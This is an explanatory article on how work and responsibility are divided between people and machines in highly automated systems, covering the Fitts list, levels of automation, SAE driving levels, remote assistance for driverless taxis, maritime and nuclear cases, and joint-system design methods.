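# Human and machine roles in highly automated systems, and who is responsible across the system's life

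## Tasks, roles and the four meanings of responsibility

A highly automated system is a machine, or a set of connected machines, that does for long stretches what once took a person's continuous attention. Examples include driverless taxis, aircraft autopilots, crewless ships and software that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack. Hardly any of these systems run without people. Different people design them, label their training data, approve them, monitor them and clean their sensors, and bystanders encounter them in the street. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers study how people and machines divide the work, and who should answer when it goes wrong.

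The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), a British professional body for specialists in how people and equipment work together, published *Human Factors in highly automated systems* (2022), a guide for non-specialists that sets out nine principles. One is that automation nearly always changes people's role in a system and seldom removes it. These changes are often unintended, and they can make the remaining human tasks harder and disrupt the lines of communication and authority that people relied on.

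### Four functions in every task

CIEHF divides a task into four core functions: acquiring information, extracting meaning from it, making a decision and taking action. Two decades earlier, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and to what extent. Engineers call this extent the level of automation.

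A person, a machine or the two together can perform each function. Before a car changes lane on a motorway, the driver can look over her shoulder for traffic, a radar in the rear bumper can detect it, or she can check the mirror while the radar lights a warning lamp. Interpretation includes working out that the van behind is closing too fast. A driver does this by eye and software does it by measuring speeds; in some cars both do it, and the driver has to reconcile the results. The driver can decide whether to go or wait, the software can decide, or the software can propose the move and wait for her to confirm it. To carry out the action, she can turn the wheel, a motor in the steering column can turn it, or the motor can add a small force to hers.

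The mix of human and machine work can differ from one function to the next. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, describe software they are developing for patients with Type II diabetes. Clinics gather test results, and the software uses them to predict whether a patient's risk of a particular complication within six months is "High" or "Low". The clinician treats the prediction as a second opinion and can set it aside, for instance because she knows which treatment the patient prefers. The clinician and the software share the interpretation, while the decision and the action stay with the clinician, a division that the word "automated" would not convey to an outsider.

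### Authority, control and responsibility

We can know who performs a function without knowing who is allowed to perform it or who answers for the result. Authority is permission to take or stop an action, and control is the ability to do so. Responsibility, in its broadest sense, is having to answer for what happens. In everyday speech, a person "in charge" has all three, as the captain of an old-fashioned ship more or less did.

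Automation can mean that the four kinds of responsibility do not all fall on the same person. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) describe an imaginary accident at sea in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship by remote control and sees that it will hit another vessel. Before the operator can change course, the radio link fails. Software on board detects the failure and takes over the steering. It is raining heavily, salt covers the camera lenses, and the software does not identify the other vessel in time. Several of that vessel's crew die.

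The operator had the authority to change course and apparently kept it throughout the story, but control had passed to the software. For legal responsibility, Porter and colleagues assume that a defective-product claim succeeds against the ship's manufacturer, even though it had nobody at the controls. Because authority, control and responsibility can be split in this way, CIEHF wants designers to state where each lies for every function that a machine can perform.

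### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsibility" has several meanings, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated with a story about a drunken sea captain, reproduced in a chapter of *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, meaning that this was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Hart called these role and causal responsibility. He also distinguished liability responsibility and capacity responsibility, which is roughly soundness of mind.

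Porter and colleagues adapt the scheme by assuming that the people concerned have capacity and by listing moral responsibility separately from legal liability. The four senses apply to the collision they discuss as follows.

| Sense | Meaning | In the collision at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Role responsibility | The duties that come with a job or position | The operator must keep clear of other vessels; the owner must see that the cameras are maintained |
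| Causal responsibility | Having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault | The failed link, the salt on the lenses and the software all contributed |
| Legal liability | Being open to an order, a payment or a punishment under law | The manufacturer has to pay compensation |
| Moral responsibility | Deserving praise or blame for an outcome | Not the operator, who had no means of sending the signal; possibly those who judged the software safe enough to install |

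Causal responsibility is the least demanding of the four meanings. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory: a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Many factors meet this test, including storms and software. Meeting it does not imply fault, but people often hear an accusation anyway. Porter and colleagues cite a document in which NHS England, the body that runs the English health service, advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues reply that causation is only one of several conditions for blame, so investigators can trace causes without accusing anyone.

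A role can carry tasks, moral duties and legal duties. Software can have only tasks, since it is not a legal person and, according to Porter and colleagues, is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act differently. Porter and colleagues propose four checks for whether a role is reasonable to give someone. Its description should be clear, it should suit the setting, the person should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not conflict with their other duties. A role that requires a driver to take over instantly from an automated car fails the check that the person can carry it out. An engineer whose deadline leaves no time to make the product safe has conflicting duties.

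The conditions for legal liability depend on the branch of law. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a crime generally requires both the prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind. A claim in negligence requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a harm within the scope of the duty. Strict product liability, by contrast, does not depend on carelessness, and vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong. Vicarious liability is hard to reconcile with Porter and colleagues' scheme, which makes causal responsibility a necessary condition of liability. Ryan and colleagues, a team with largely the same members, accept that a party can be vicariously responsible for a harm it did not help cause.

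Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into two stages. An outcome is attributable to someone who helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another. The outcome is not attributable to the ship's operator, because no choice the operator made could have restored the link. Companies can bear moral responsibility too, though Porter and colleagues think a company's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members.

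### Looking forward and looking back

Before anything has gone wrong, people need to know who must do what, which is a question of role responsibility. After a harm, they want to know who answers for it, so liability and moral blame matter most. Causal responsibility matters both before and after, since engineers trace possible causes to prevent accidents and investigators trace actual ones to explain them.

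Ryan and colleagues illustrate the shift with a test car that carries a safety driver, who watches the automation and intervenes when needed. Looking forward, the software's task is to warn about a pedestrian in the car's path, and the driver's task is to prevent the collision. If the warning comes late, the driver reacts late and the car hits someone, both the software and the driver contributed, but only the driver can be guilty or liable. If the late warning left her no real chance to react, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems nobody can fairly take the moral blame. Anyone who had asked how the driver would cope with a late warning could have seen the defect in the forward-looking description.

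Such questions arise long before the driver gets into the car. A system's life runs through roughly these stages:

1. First idea: managers and investors settle what the system is for and the operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and users it has to cope with.
2. Design and development: engineers build it, with data, software libraries and components from many suppliers.
3. Testing and approval: safety engineers assemble the evidence, often in an assurance case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use), and a regulator may examine it.
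4. Use: operators, passengers, clinicians and patients meet the system, as do people who never chose to.
5. Maintenance and updates: technicians look after the hardware, and developers alter the software.
6. Retirement: somebody withdraws the system and deals with whatever still depends on it.

"Through-life" describes work that covers all of these. The stages overlap in practice, and Ryan and colleagues point out that some machine-learning systems keep adapting after release. So many people contribute that it can be hard, even in principle, to say which of them is responsible for a given outcome. Political theorists and ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Early contributions also tend to be the least visible. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance on automated vehicles, draws on analyses of road accidents to suggest that failures usually blamed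 on human error may stem from wrong design assumptions.

### A taxi at a road closure

In this invented case, late one evening, a driverless taxi with one passenger reaches a street where a repair crew has set out cones and a barrier. The cones leave a gap on the left wide enough for a car. The taxi's software detects the cones but cannot determine whether they close the whole street or only the right-hand lane. It stops the taxi and sends a question to a remote assistant in another city about whether the taxi may pass on the left. She answers yes after seeing a van go through the gap on camera, and the taxi drives on.

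Three of the four functions are easy to assign. The taxi's sensors acquire the information, and the assistant sees only what they send her. She and the software both interpret it, and the software alone steers and accelerates. The decision to go is harder to assign, because it was hers if her "yes" was permission, but the software's if her "yes" was one more piece of information for it to combine with everything else. The wording of the question does not settle which it was, and the engineer who wrote the software may well see it differently from the woman who has a few seconds to reply.

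Suppose the taxi drives past the cones and injures a road worker. Her answer, the software's response to it and probably the layout of the cones all contributed to the injury. Whether she deserves blame depends on what the pictures showed and whether she had a real opportunity to say no. A court would ask what duty she owed and whether she breached it, though the worker's lawyer might prefer to sue her employer or the taxi's manufacturer. Whoever at the company gave her this role also had a forward-looking responsibility to check that a person can judge a road closure from those cameras.

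Real companies do something close to this. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its *Fleet response* (2024) gives almost the same example. At an unusual arrangement of cones, the vehicle may contact a human agent to confirm which lane they close. In the most complex cases, the agent can propose a path. Waymo maintains that the vehicle remains in control at all times, and its *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the software can use or reject the agent's advice. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, describes a similar arrangement in a response published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Aurora's specialists may inform or advise a truck, for example at an unusual road closure, but do not operate it.

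This is remote assistance, whereas in remote driving a distant person steers and brakes the vehicle directly. A company can use both. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla's remote staff can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

The software can reject advice, but how much this helps in practice is disputed. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, replied "No". The US accident investigator, the NTSB, reports that the vehicle then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned had given assurances that their software would ignore dangerous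 advice, and his office argues that the incident casts doubt on this. The incident shows that a vehicle can act on a wrong answer in traffic, but not how often this happens, and the companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects the companies' vocabulary. He writes that all driverless taxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the taxi and the assistant are acceptably safe in combination. Calling someone who only answers questions a "driver" stretches the word, but his point about combined safety holds whatever the assistant's job title is.

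### Five views of where the line lies

People who agree on every detail of the taxi's evening can still disagree about what the assistant was there for and who should answer for the injury. Five views recur:

- Designers can divide a system's tasks between people and machines, giving each task to whichever is better suited to it.
- People and machines form one system, and designers should treat them as such; Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, argue for designing the "joint operator–automation system" because people's role grows more important as automation grows more powerful.
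- A person must stay in charge, so that the system responds to human reasons and somebody can answer for its conduct.
- The company that builds or runs the system should answer for what it does, since the people nearest to an accident often had little say in how the system works.
- Responsibility belongs to many parties at many stages, and someone has to map it across the system's whole life.

The views differ on points that evidence can at least partly settle. Keeping a person in charge protects nobody if a supervisor with little to do cannot notice trouble and step in quickly enough. A written division of tasks may mislead if automation that appears to remove people actually moves them to distant offices and data-labelling firms. The case for making the company answerable is stronger if courts and the public tend to blame the nearest person than if they already consider those higher up.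 An allocation of responsibilities made before release is of limited use if nobody updates it when the software or the street changes.

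## The view that tasks can be divided between human and machine

Function allocation is the practice of deciding which tasks in a system people do and which machines do. A simple argument for it is that every automated system divides the work somehow, and a division that somebody chose and wrote down is easier to check than one that nobody noticed making. For example, an engineer writing software for a driverless taxi has to decide in advance whether the taxi may pass a row of cones on its own or must ask a person first. If she doesn't consider the question, the software will still do one or the other.

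Regulators want the division in writing because they approve systems they did not build. In October 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced draft licensing rules under which the builder of an advanced reactor would have to submit its function allocation. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work for the NRC, describe the proposal in a preprint review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*. Road regulators have to say which vehicles a rule covers. In June 2026 China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported the formal approval of the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. Such a regulation needs some way to distinguish these systems from driver aids.

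After a crash, a court can hardly begin to decide who is responsible without knowing whether the person or the system was in control, though that alone does not settle the question. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that Chinese carmakers often escaped blame by arguing that a feature was merely an assistant and that the driver had failed to pay attention. In August 2026, China released two mandatory standards, one for driver assistance and one for self-driving cars, whose makers will bear some legal responsibility. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association expects recorded data to show within seconds whether a person or the system was driving, but the data can do so only if someone has already defined what counts as driving.

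### The Fitts list

Research on function allocation dates from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, which the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues. It contains eleven short statements comparing people with the machines of the day. People appeared to be better at detecting small amounts of light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines appeared to be better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, at repetitive work, at storing information briefly and then erasing it, at deductive reasoning (including calculation) and at doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

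Human factors specialists have criticised the list for decades and gone on citing it. In 1962 Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, explain its survival by treating it as a scientific theory and judging it on six criteria:

- Plausibility: it assumes that performance is the main reason to automate, which is usually true.
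- Explanatory adequacy: its statements do not contradict one another, and they rest on what psychologists knew about human limits.
- Interpretability: anyone can understand it.
- Simplicity: it has no equations or interlocking parts.
- Descriptive adequacy: it matches how designers have in fact divided work, with machines collecting data and running routine controls while operators diagnose and plan.
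- Generalisability: it applies to physical and mental work in many industries and, more arguably, across six decades.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list only as an explanation of allocations that people have already made, and they say explicitly that its purpose is not to guide engineering decisions. Yet a 1997 review that they cite found that practitioners used the list, or variants of it, more than any other allocation technique. Their claim that the list holds over time is the weakest of the six. They conceded in 2011 that machines had overtaken people on some of its eleven points. The underlying rule, that a job should go to whichever of person or machine does it better, has held up longer than the entries, which need repeated revision. Fitts and his colleagues expected this, since they warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do.

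The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan raised a more awkward objection in 1963, as James Reason did later. If engineers can describe a task exactly, they can build a machine to do it, so people are left with the tasks nobody could describe. De Winter and Dodou answer that the list credits people with abilities, such as judgment, that resist mechanical description. That answer weakens each time a machine acquires one of those abilities. In practice, designers often do leave people with the leftover tasks, as Jordan feared. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes two common alternatives to comparing people with machines: automate everything possible and leave operators the rest, or automate only where a machine costs less than a person. In both cases, designers decide what to automate without considering what the remaining job is like.

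Much of the later criticism of function allocation, including the claim that dividing tasks between people and machines changes the tasks, has a precedent in the 1951 report that started the approach. In it, Fitts and his colleagues urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. They expected pilots who relied on automatic landing equipment to lose some of their skill at landing by hand, and they wanted operators to have active work because activity keeps people alert.

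### Ten steps, then four scales

The Fitts list assigns each task permanently to either the human or the machine, which suits few real systems. Inagaki gives the example of lateral and vertical control of an airliner. Pilots usually handle both during take-off, may hand vertical control to automation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take either back for the descent. A person and a machine can also perform the same function at the same time, as when a car adds a little force to the driver's steering.

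Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale in 1978 that allows for such mixtures. In the simplified version that Sheridan gave in 1992, it runs as follows:

1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
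7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person if it judges that it should.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Steps 5 and 6 look similar on paper but differ greatly in use. If the person is distracted and does not reply, the machine does not act at step 5 but goes ahead at step 6.

A single number is too coarse for most systems, because a machine can gather nearly all the information without making any of the decisions. In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore gave a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Inagaki's aircraft examples show why this is useful to a designer. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the sensors detect it, but the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches a certain height,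 perhaps 400 feet, to avoid distracting the crew. The machine both acquires the information and filters it. An airliner's collision-avoidance system determines that another aircraft is too close and issues an instruction to climb. Inagaki places it at step 4 for the decision, because pilots who are sure the instruction is wrong may disregard it, and at step 4 for the action, because the system cannot move the controls.

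Considering the level of automation separately for each function also reveals functions with too little. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to an automatic warning of high ground, but the speed brakes they had extended earlier did not retract automatically, and the aircraft crashed with them still out. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically at full thrust could have prevented the crash.

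### What passes to the machine on the road

The best-known scale today is for cars and comes from SAE International, an engineering body that sets vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", roughly the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road, and on who deals with failures.

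At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and responds to whatever the car misses. At Level 3 the car also watches and responds, so it performs the whole driving task. The person may look away but has to be ready to take over when the car signals. If she does not take over, the car may do something cruder, such as stopping in its lane. At Level 4 no occupant needs to be ready to take over. After a serious failure, the car has to bring itself to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, for instance by parking at the roadside. A Level 4 car can do this only within its operating domain, while Level 5 has no such limit.

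Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 may change the person's job without changing anything a passer-by could see. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe their simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. On the drive that represented Level 2, people had to keep reading signs on the road ahead. On the Level 3 drive, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. After the failure, drivers on the Level 3 drive took longer to regain control and left their lane more often. The test is a little unfair to Level 3, because a Level 3 system is supposed to alert the driver when it needs help, but it shows that the driver's assigned role can matter when the automation fails in the same way.

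SAE defines its levels narrowly. A "role" is what the design expects of a person, regardless of what they actually do, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver. A level describes the feature in use, not the vehicle, which may have several features. Automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance fall outside the scale because they intervene only briefly. The document is descriptive and sets no requirements, although one of its stated purposes is to help define the scope of laws. Lawmakers can choose another basis, as Britain did with its own statutory test for self-driving.

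The April 2021 edition is still current. Its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), was listed as current but under review in September 2026, and DIN's entry for it in the German standards catalogue dates the start of a revision to August 2023. The 2021 edition sharpened the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and introduced terms for remote support, as SAE International announced in *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Remote staff have since become common enough that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published guidance on training them. AVSC (2026) describes remote assistance as an important function for vehicles at Levels 4 and 5. A Level 4 taxi therefore stays at Level 4 however often its remote assistants answer questions.

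### The road closure, function by function

The table applies both kinds of scale to the hypothetical taxi from the previous section, which stopped at a row of cones and queried a remote assistant about passing on the left. The table also includes a Level 2 and a Level 3 car at the same closure. The last column gives the taxi's rough position on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale.

| Function | Level 2 car | Level 3 car | Level 4 taxi | Taxi's step (1 to 10) |
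|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Driver and sensors | Sensors, then the driver once the car asks her to take over | Sensors; the assistant sees what they send | About 7 |
| Extracting meaning | Driver | Software, then the driver | Software and assistant | 3: the software has narrowed the possibilities to two |
| Making the decision | Driver | Driver, after taking over | **Software or assistant?** | **5, or 7 and above** |
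| Taking action | Car, under the driver's eye, or the driver | Driver | Software | 7 or above |

The cell for the taxi's decision is hard to fill in. The software is at step 5 if the assistant's "yes" is permission, but at step 7 or above if the "yes" is information for the software to weigh. It would help to know whether the taxi ever goes without a "yes" and whether it ever stays put after one, both of which an engineer could look up.

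If the taxi needs the person's approval but can also refuse to act on it, each has a veto. The ten steps don't cover this arrangement because they measure only how independent the machine is of the person, not how independent the person is of the machine. Waymo's taxis seem to be an example, since the company says their software may reject an agent's advice.

Interpreting a situation and deciding what to do can also overlap. In the Austin school-bus incident, the car sent its remote agent only a question of fact, so the agent's formal role was to interpret. The agent's wrong answer may have determined what the car did next. If so, the agent partly made the decision without having been asked to.

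A defender of function allocation can fairly say that the table has served its purpose by showing which point the company must specify and test. The company could even fill in the cell for any one night from the program's logs, but the logs would not show what the assistant thought she was being asked.

### Do levels predict how people perform?

The levels record who does what, but designers have also hoped to use them to predict how well people would cope. The main evidence for this is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments. They ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether people's results followed the same order. Overall, more automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed and a poorer understanding of what was going on. The harm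 seemed most likely once machines selected actions as well as analysing information.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that most of this comes from students doing laboratory tasks. By their count only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. The meta-analysis expresses each result as Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 (more automation, worse results) to +1 (more automation, better results). For routine performance on the main task, the four experiments gave these values:

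- −0.82 for military personnel working outside their specialism
- 0 for active-duty military personnel on a futuristic task
- 0 for air traffic controllers
- +1 for airline pilots in a full simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own experiment, unpublished when they wrote, with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. Automation made no reliable difference to performance or workload. The operators' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of what one would expect from the pooled result.

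These figures weaken the laboratory finding less than they seem to. An experiment that compares two or three designs can yield only a few values of tau, so a +1 may rest on a single comparison. The ranking also treats two designs as equal unless the difference between them is statistically significant, so a 0 can come from an experiment too small to detect a difference. More important, only one of the five, the study of air traffic controllers, reported how people performed after a return to manual control, which is the result that matters most for safety. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody should apply the laboratory finding directly to a control room, but their table leaves open whether it would hold there, because hardly anyone had tested it.

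They were replying to David Kaber, a human factors researcher who wants to keep the levels and improve them. By their account, he admits that individual experiments conflict and that researchers need to study real operating environments. He still defends the levels as handy and as the best the field can currently offer designers, and he argues that designers should not lose them before a replacement exists. He wants finer-grained models, and he cites SAE's adoption of a scale as evidence that levels are useful.

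Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that finer detail will help after 65 years of unreliable predictions. The models need large amounts of data on human performance under specific conditions, and a 1985 review predicted that such data would probably never exist. They also report that several airlines based policies on a strict ranking of levels of automation, then dropped it because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

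The airlines' experience is strong evidence against using a single ladder of levels, but much weaker evidence against giving each function its own level. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this reply, and argue that with enough ladders, researchers end up describing each system individually and predicting nothing general. That seems correct, and it makes Kaber's argument that there is no replacement rather weak, since a designer without a reliable forecast can still observe real operators in a simulator. The dispute matters less to regulators and courts because they mostly need the level as a record of who had which job, which can be accurate even if it doesn't help predict anything.

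### The method in use now

Nuclear engineers still rely on both the old list and the levels. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper in the Idaho National Laboratory's collection, begins by asking whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either question is no, somebody has to divide the work between human and machine. Dickerson and colleagues open with the same two questions and say that the answer to both is yes in very few real cases.

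Dickerson and colleagues looked for better methods of dividing tasks between people and machines than those in the NRC's guidance, whose technical basis dates from 1983. They screened 8,729 records and kept 123 sources. About 39% of these described purely qualitative methods, 24% quantitative ones and 27% a mixture, and the quantitative methods were not significantly newer. Levels of automation were mentioned in 112 of the 123 sources. Few papers cited the Fitts list explicitly, but the reviewers found its influence in the common advice to give routine work to machines and keep decisions with people.

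Most of the papers recommended a middle level, around steps 5 and 6 on the ten-step scale. The papers that discussed how to keep people involved also favoured moving tasks between human and machine during operation over fixing the division in advance. In one assembly system, a robot takes on more of the work when its human partner slows down or makes mistakes, and gives it back when the partner recovers. This agreement has some value, but much of it is about what designers should do, and the experiments gave conflicting results. The reviewers also left out research on driving because they judged its tasks too different from running a reactor.

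Dickerson and colleagues' worked example is a burst tube in a steam generator, where reactor heat makes steam. The protection system should shut the reactor down automatically, with the operator as backup. The operator then follows a written procedure to isolate the damaged generator, closing valves and redirecting water. Automation could take over many of those steps while she concentrates on harder judgments. Meanwhile, natural circulation moves cooling water over the fuel without anyone's help. Dickerson and colleagues count this as an allocation too. That stretches the word, but it is useful in practice because somebody still has to monitor the cooling, and a maintenance error such as leaving a valve closed can disable it.

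AI companies have begun to measure their own work in a similar way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures from its own scale of how far Claude has taken over the company's research and development. It reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of that work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

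Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, which assess its own products. The headline figure of 26% also combines functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would keep separate. A model that leads a project might be choosing the question, planning the experiment or only running it.

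## The view that human and machine form one system

Function allocation could not determine whether the taxi's software or its remote assistant decided to drive past the cones. Some researchers think this is because there is no fixed line between human and machine. They treat people and machines that work together as one unit, called a joint system. Where the line between them falls depends on the situation and on what the person drawing it wants to know.

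In the taxi case, the assistant relied on the software's pictures and question, and the software relied on her answer. A sharper camera would not help if the question misled her, and even a better assistant could not make up for a camera that missed half the street. Researchers who hold this view therefore study how the person and the software depend on each other.

### Why replacing a person's part changes the rest

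In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticise the Fitts list and the methods descended from it. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". These methods assume that a machine can take over a person's part of the work without changing anything else. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, and that a list of who does what cannot capture these changes. They think designers should ask how to make people and machines work well together.

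Critics call the idea that a machine can cleanly replace a person the substitution myth. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) describe how their team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) entered a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In one of the three tasks, a distant operator had to get a simulated humanoid robot to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

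The team tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful attempt and playing it back as a script. The robot could not detect whether it had hold of the hose. An operator moving the hand step by step can check the grip along the way, but the script ran without stopping for a check. After many failures, the team made the script play one step at a time and show the next movement in advance. The operator could now see a mistake coming but could not correct it, so a failure still meant abandoning the script and recording another. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

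The operator's job had changed from moving a hand to judging a script's next move. In the contest, the team used about ten scripts in each of its five attempts at the hose task, and half the scripts ran without intervention. In an average attempt, the operator paused scripts nine times to check them and corrected seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts failed anyway, and the operator recovered from all eight by retrying or using another method.

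A defender of function allocation could reply that the team had merely forgotten to allocate the task of checking the grip. This is partly right, because the team's own analysis listed the check as something the robot could not do. But assigning the check to the operator would not have been enough, because the operator had no opportunity to make it in the first script and no way to act on it in the second.

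### Where a joint system ends

Anyone who treats a person and a machine as one system has to say what else belongs to it. In their 2005 book on joint cognitive systems, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed including an element if it matters to the system's function and the system can control it. They use "joint cognitive systems" to mean people and machines that together keep some process under control.

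The software, the cameras and the remote assistant all pass both tests for the company that runs the taxi, because the company controls them and they affect whether the taxi gets past the cones. Rain, which blurs the cameras, and the position of the cones also affect this, but the company cannot control either, so they are part of the environment that the system has to cope with. The company can control the music in the cabin, but the music does not affect whether the taxi gets past the cones, so it is outside the system too.

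The same rule gives different boundaries for different purposes. A city official who wants fewer taxis stuck at roadworks can tell repair crews how to set out cones, so the crews are inside her system. A psychologist studying how assistants read camera pictures may draw the boundary around one assistant and her screen, and treat the taxi as part of the environment.

This flexibility could tempt a company to draw a boundary that leaves out its own decisions, but the two tests limit how far it can go. A company that trains its assistants and writes the questions they answer clearly controls both, and both matter to what the taxi does.

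Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, show what can go wrong when designers choose the wrong boundary for a system. They consider a future warship that runs largely by itself, with a small crew making the key decisions. They reserve the word "autonomy" for software that adapts to changes and performs a complete task. They admit that what counts as a complete task is somewhat subjective, because every system is part of a larger one, and that the boundary may later shift. Cruise control, for example, can hold a car's speed without help, but that is only a small part of driving. Even a car that could complete any single journey alone would not necessarily meet all its owner's driving needs.

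Suppose software runs a ship's generators. It may be able to keep them turning at the right speed without anyone's help. But if the task is to keep the ship supplied with electricity during a battle, someone may have to reroute the power after a missile hits. That person needs to understand a system that may have run without them for weeks.

Frizell and Weir give the example of a team whose leader supervises several operators, each of whom controls one subtask with some automatic help. To reduce the crew, a designer automates two of these jobs and has one person monitor both. The wider task still depends on someone noticing when the automation fails, though the designer may believe that the two subtasks now run without people. Frizell and Weir think people are poor at such monitoring. They warn that designers who draw the system's boundary too narrowly may overlook the operator's need to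 stay attentive, keep in practice and have an up-to-date picture of events.

Adding more automation does not necessarily solve the problem. Designers could add software that tries to recover the system before a person has to. If that software also fails, the person steps in later, when the damage is worse, and knows less about how it happened.

Frizell and Weir recommend that designers either leave the operator in control, with automatic help, or automate a task so completely that nobody expects a person to step in. In the second case, the navy has to accept that the software will sometimes fail. This divides tasks fairly sharply between people and machines, even though Frizell and Weir insist on designing the ship as a whole. They consider the Fitts list still broadly true, and they use levels of automation, but assign them to the ship's separate systems rather than to the entire crewed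 ship. They argue from general knowledge of human strengths and from hypothetical crews, with no measurements from a real ship.

### Interdependence analysis

Johnson and colleagues offer engineers a procedure for designing a joint system. It starts from two kinds of dependency. A dependency is hard when one party cannot do the job without the other, as when a robot needs help with a load too heavy for it. It is soft when help is optional but useful, as when one colleague tells another that it has started to rain. In Johnson and colleagues' experience, how teams handle soft dependencies often distinguishes great teams from good ones.

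Their method, interdependence analysis, uses a table that designers revise as the system develops. The steps are roughly these:

1. Break the task into parts, and list what each part requires someone to sense, know, decide or do.
2. List the different ways the team could do each part, naming who performs it and who supports the performer.
3. Rate the performer. Green means able to do it, yellow means not perfectly reliable, orange means having some of the ability but not enough, and red means having none.
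4. Rate the supporter, for whom the colours have other meanings. Red means unable to help, orange means that the performer cannot manage without the help, yellow means that the help would make the work more reliable, and green means that it would make the work more efficient.
5. Choose which of these relationships to support, and write down what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
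6. Build something that meets those requirements, then revisit the table, because the new feature may have changed other relationships.

In this scheme, observing means seeing and understanding the relevant facts about the other party and the task. Predicting means knowing the other's next actions well enough to rely on them. Directing means influencing what the other does, through commands or milder means such as warnings. Designers should aim for enough of each, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

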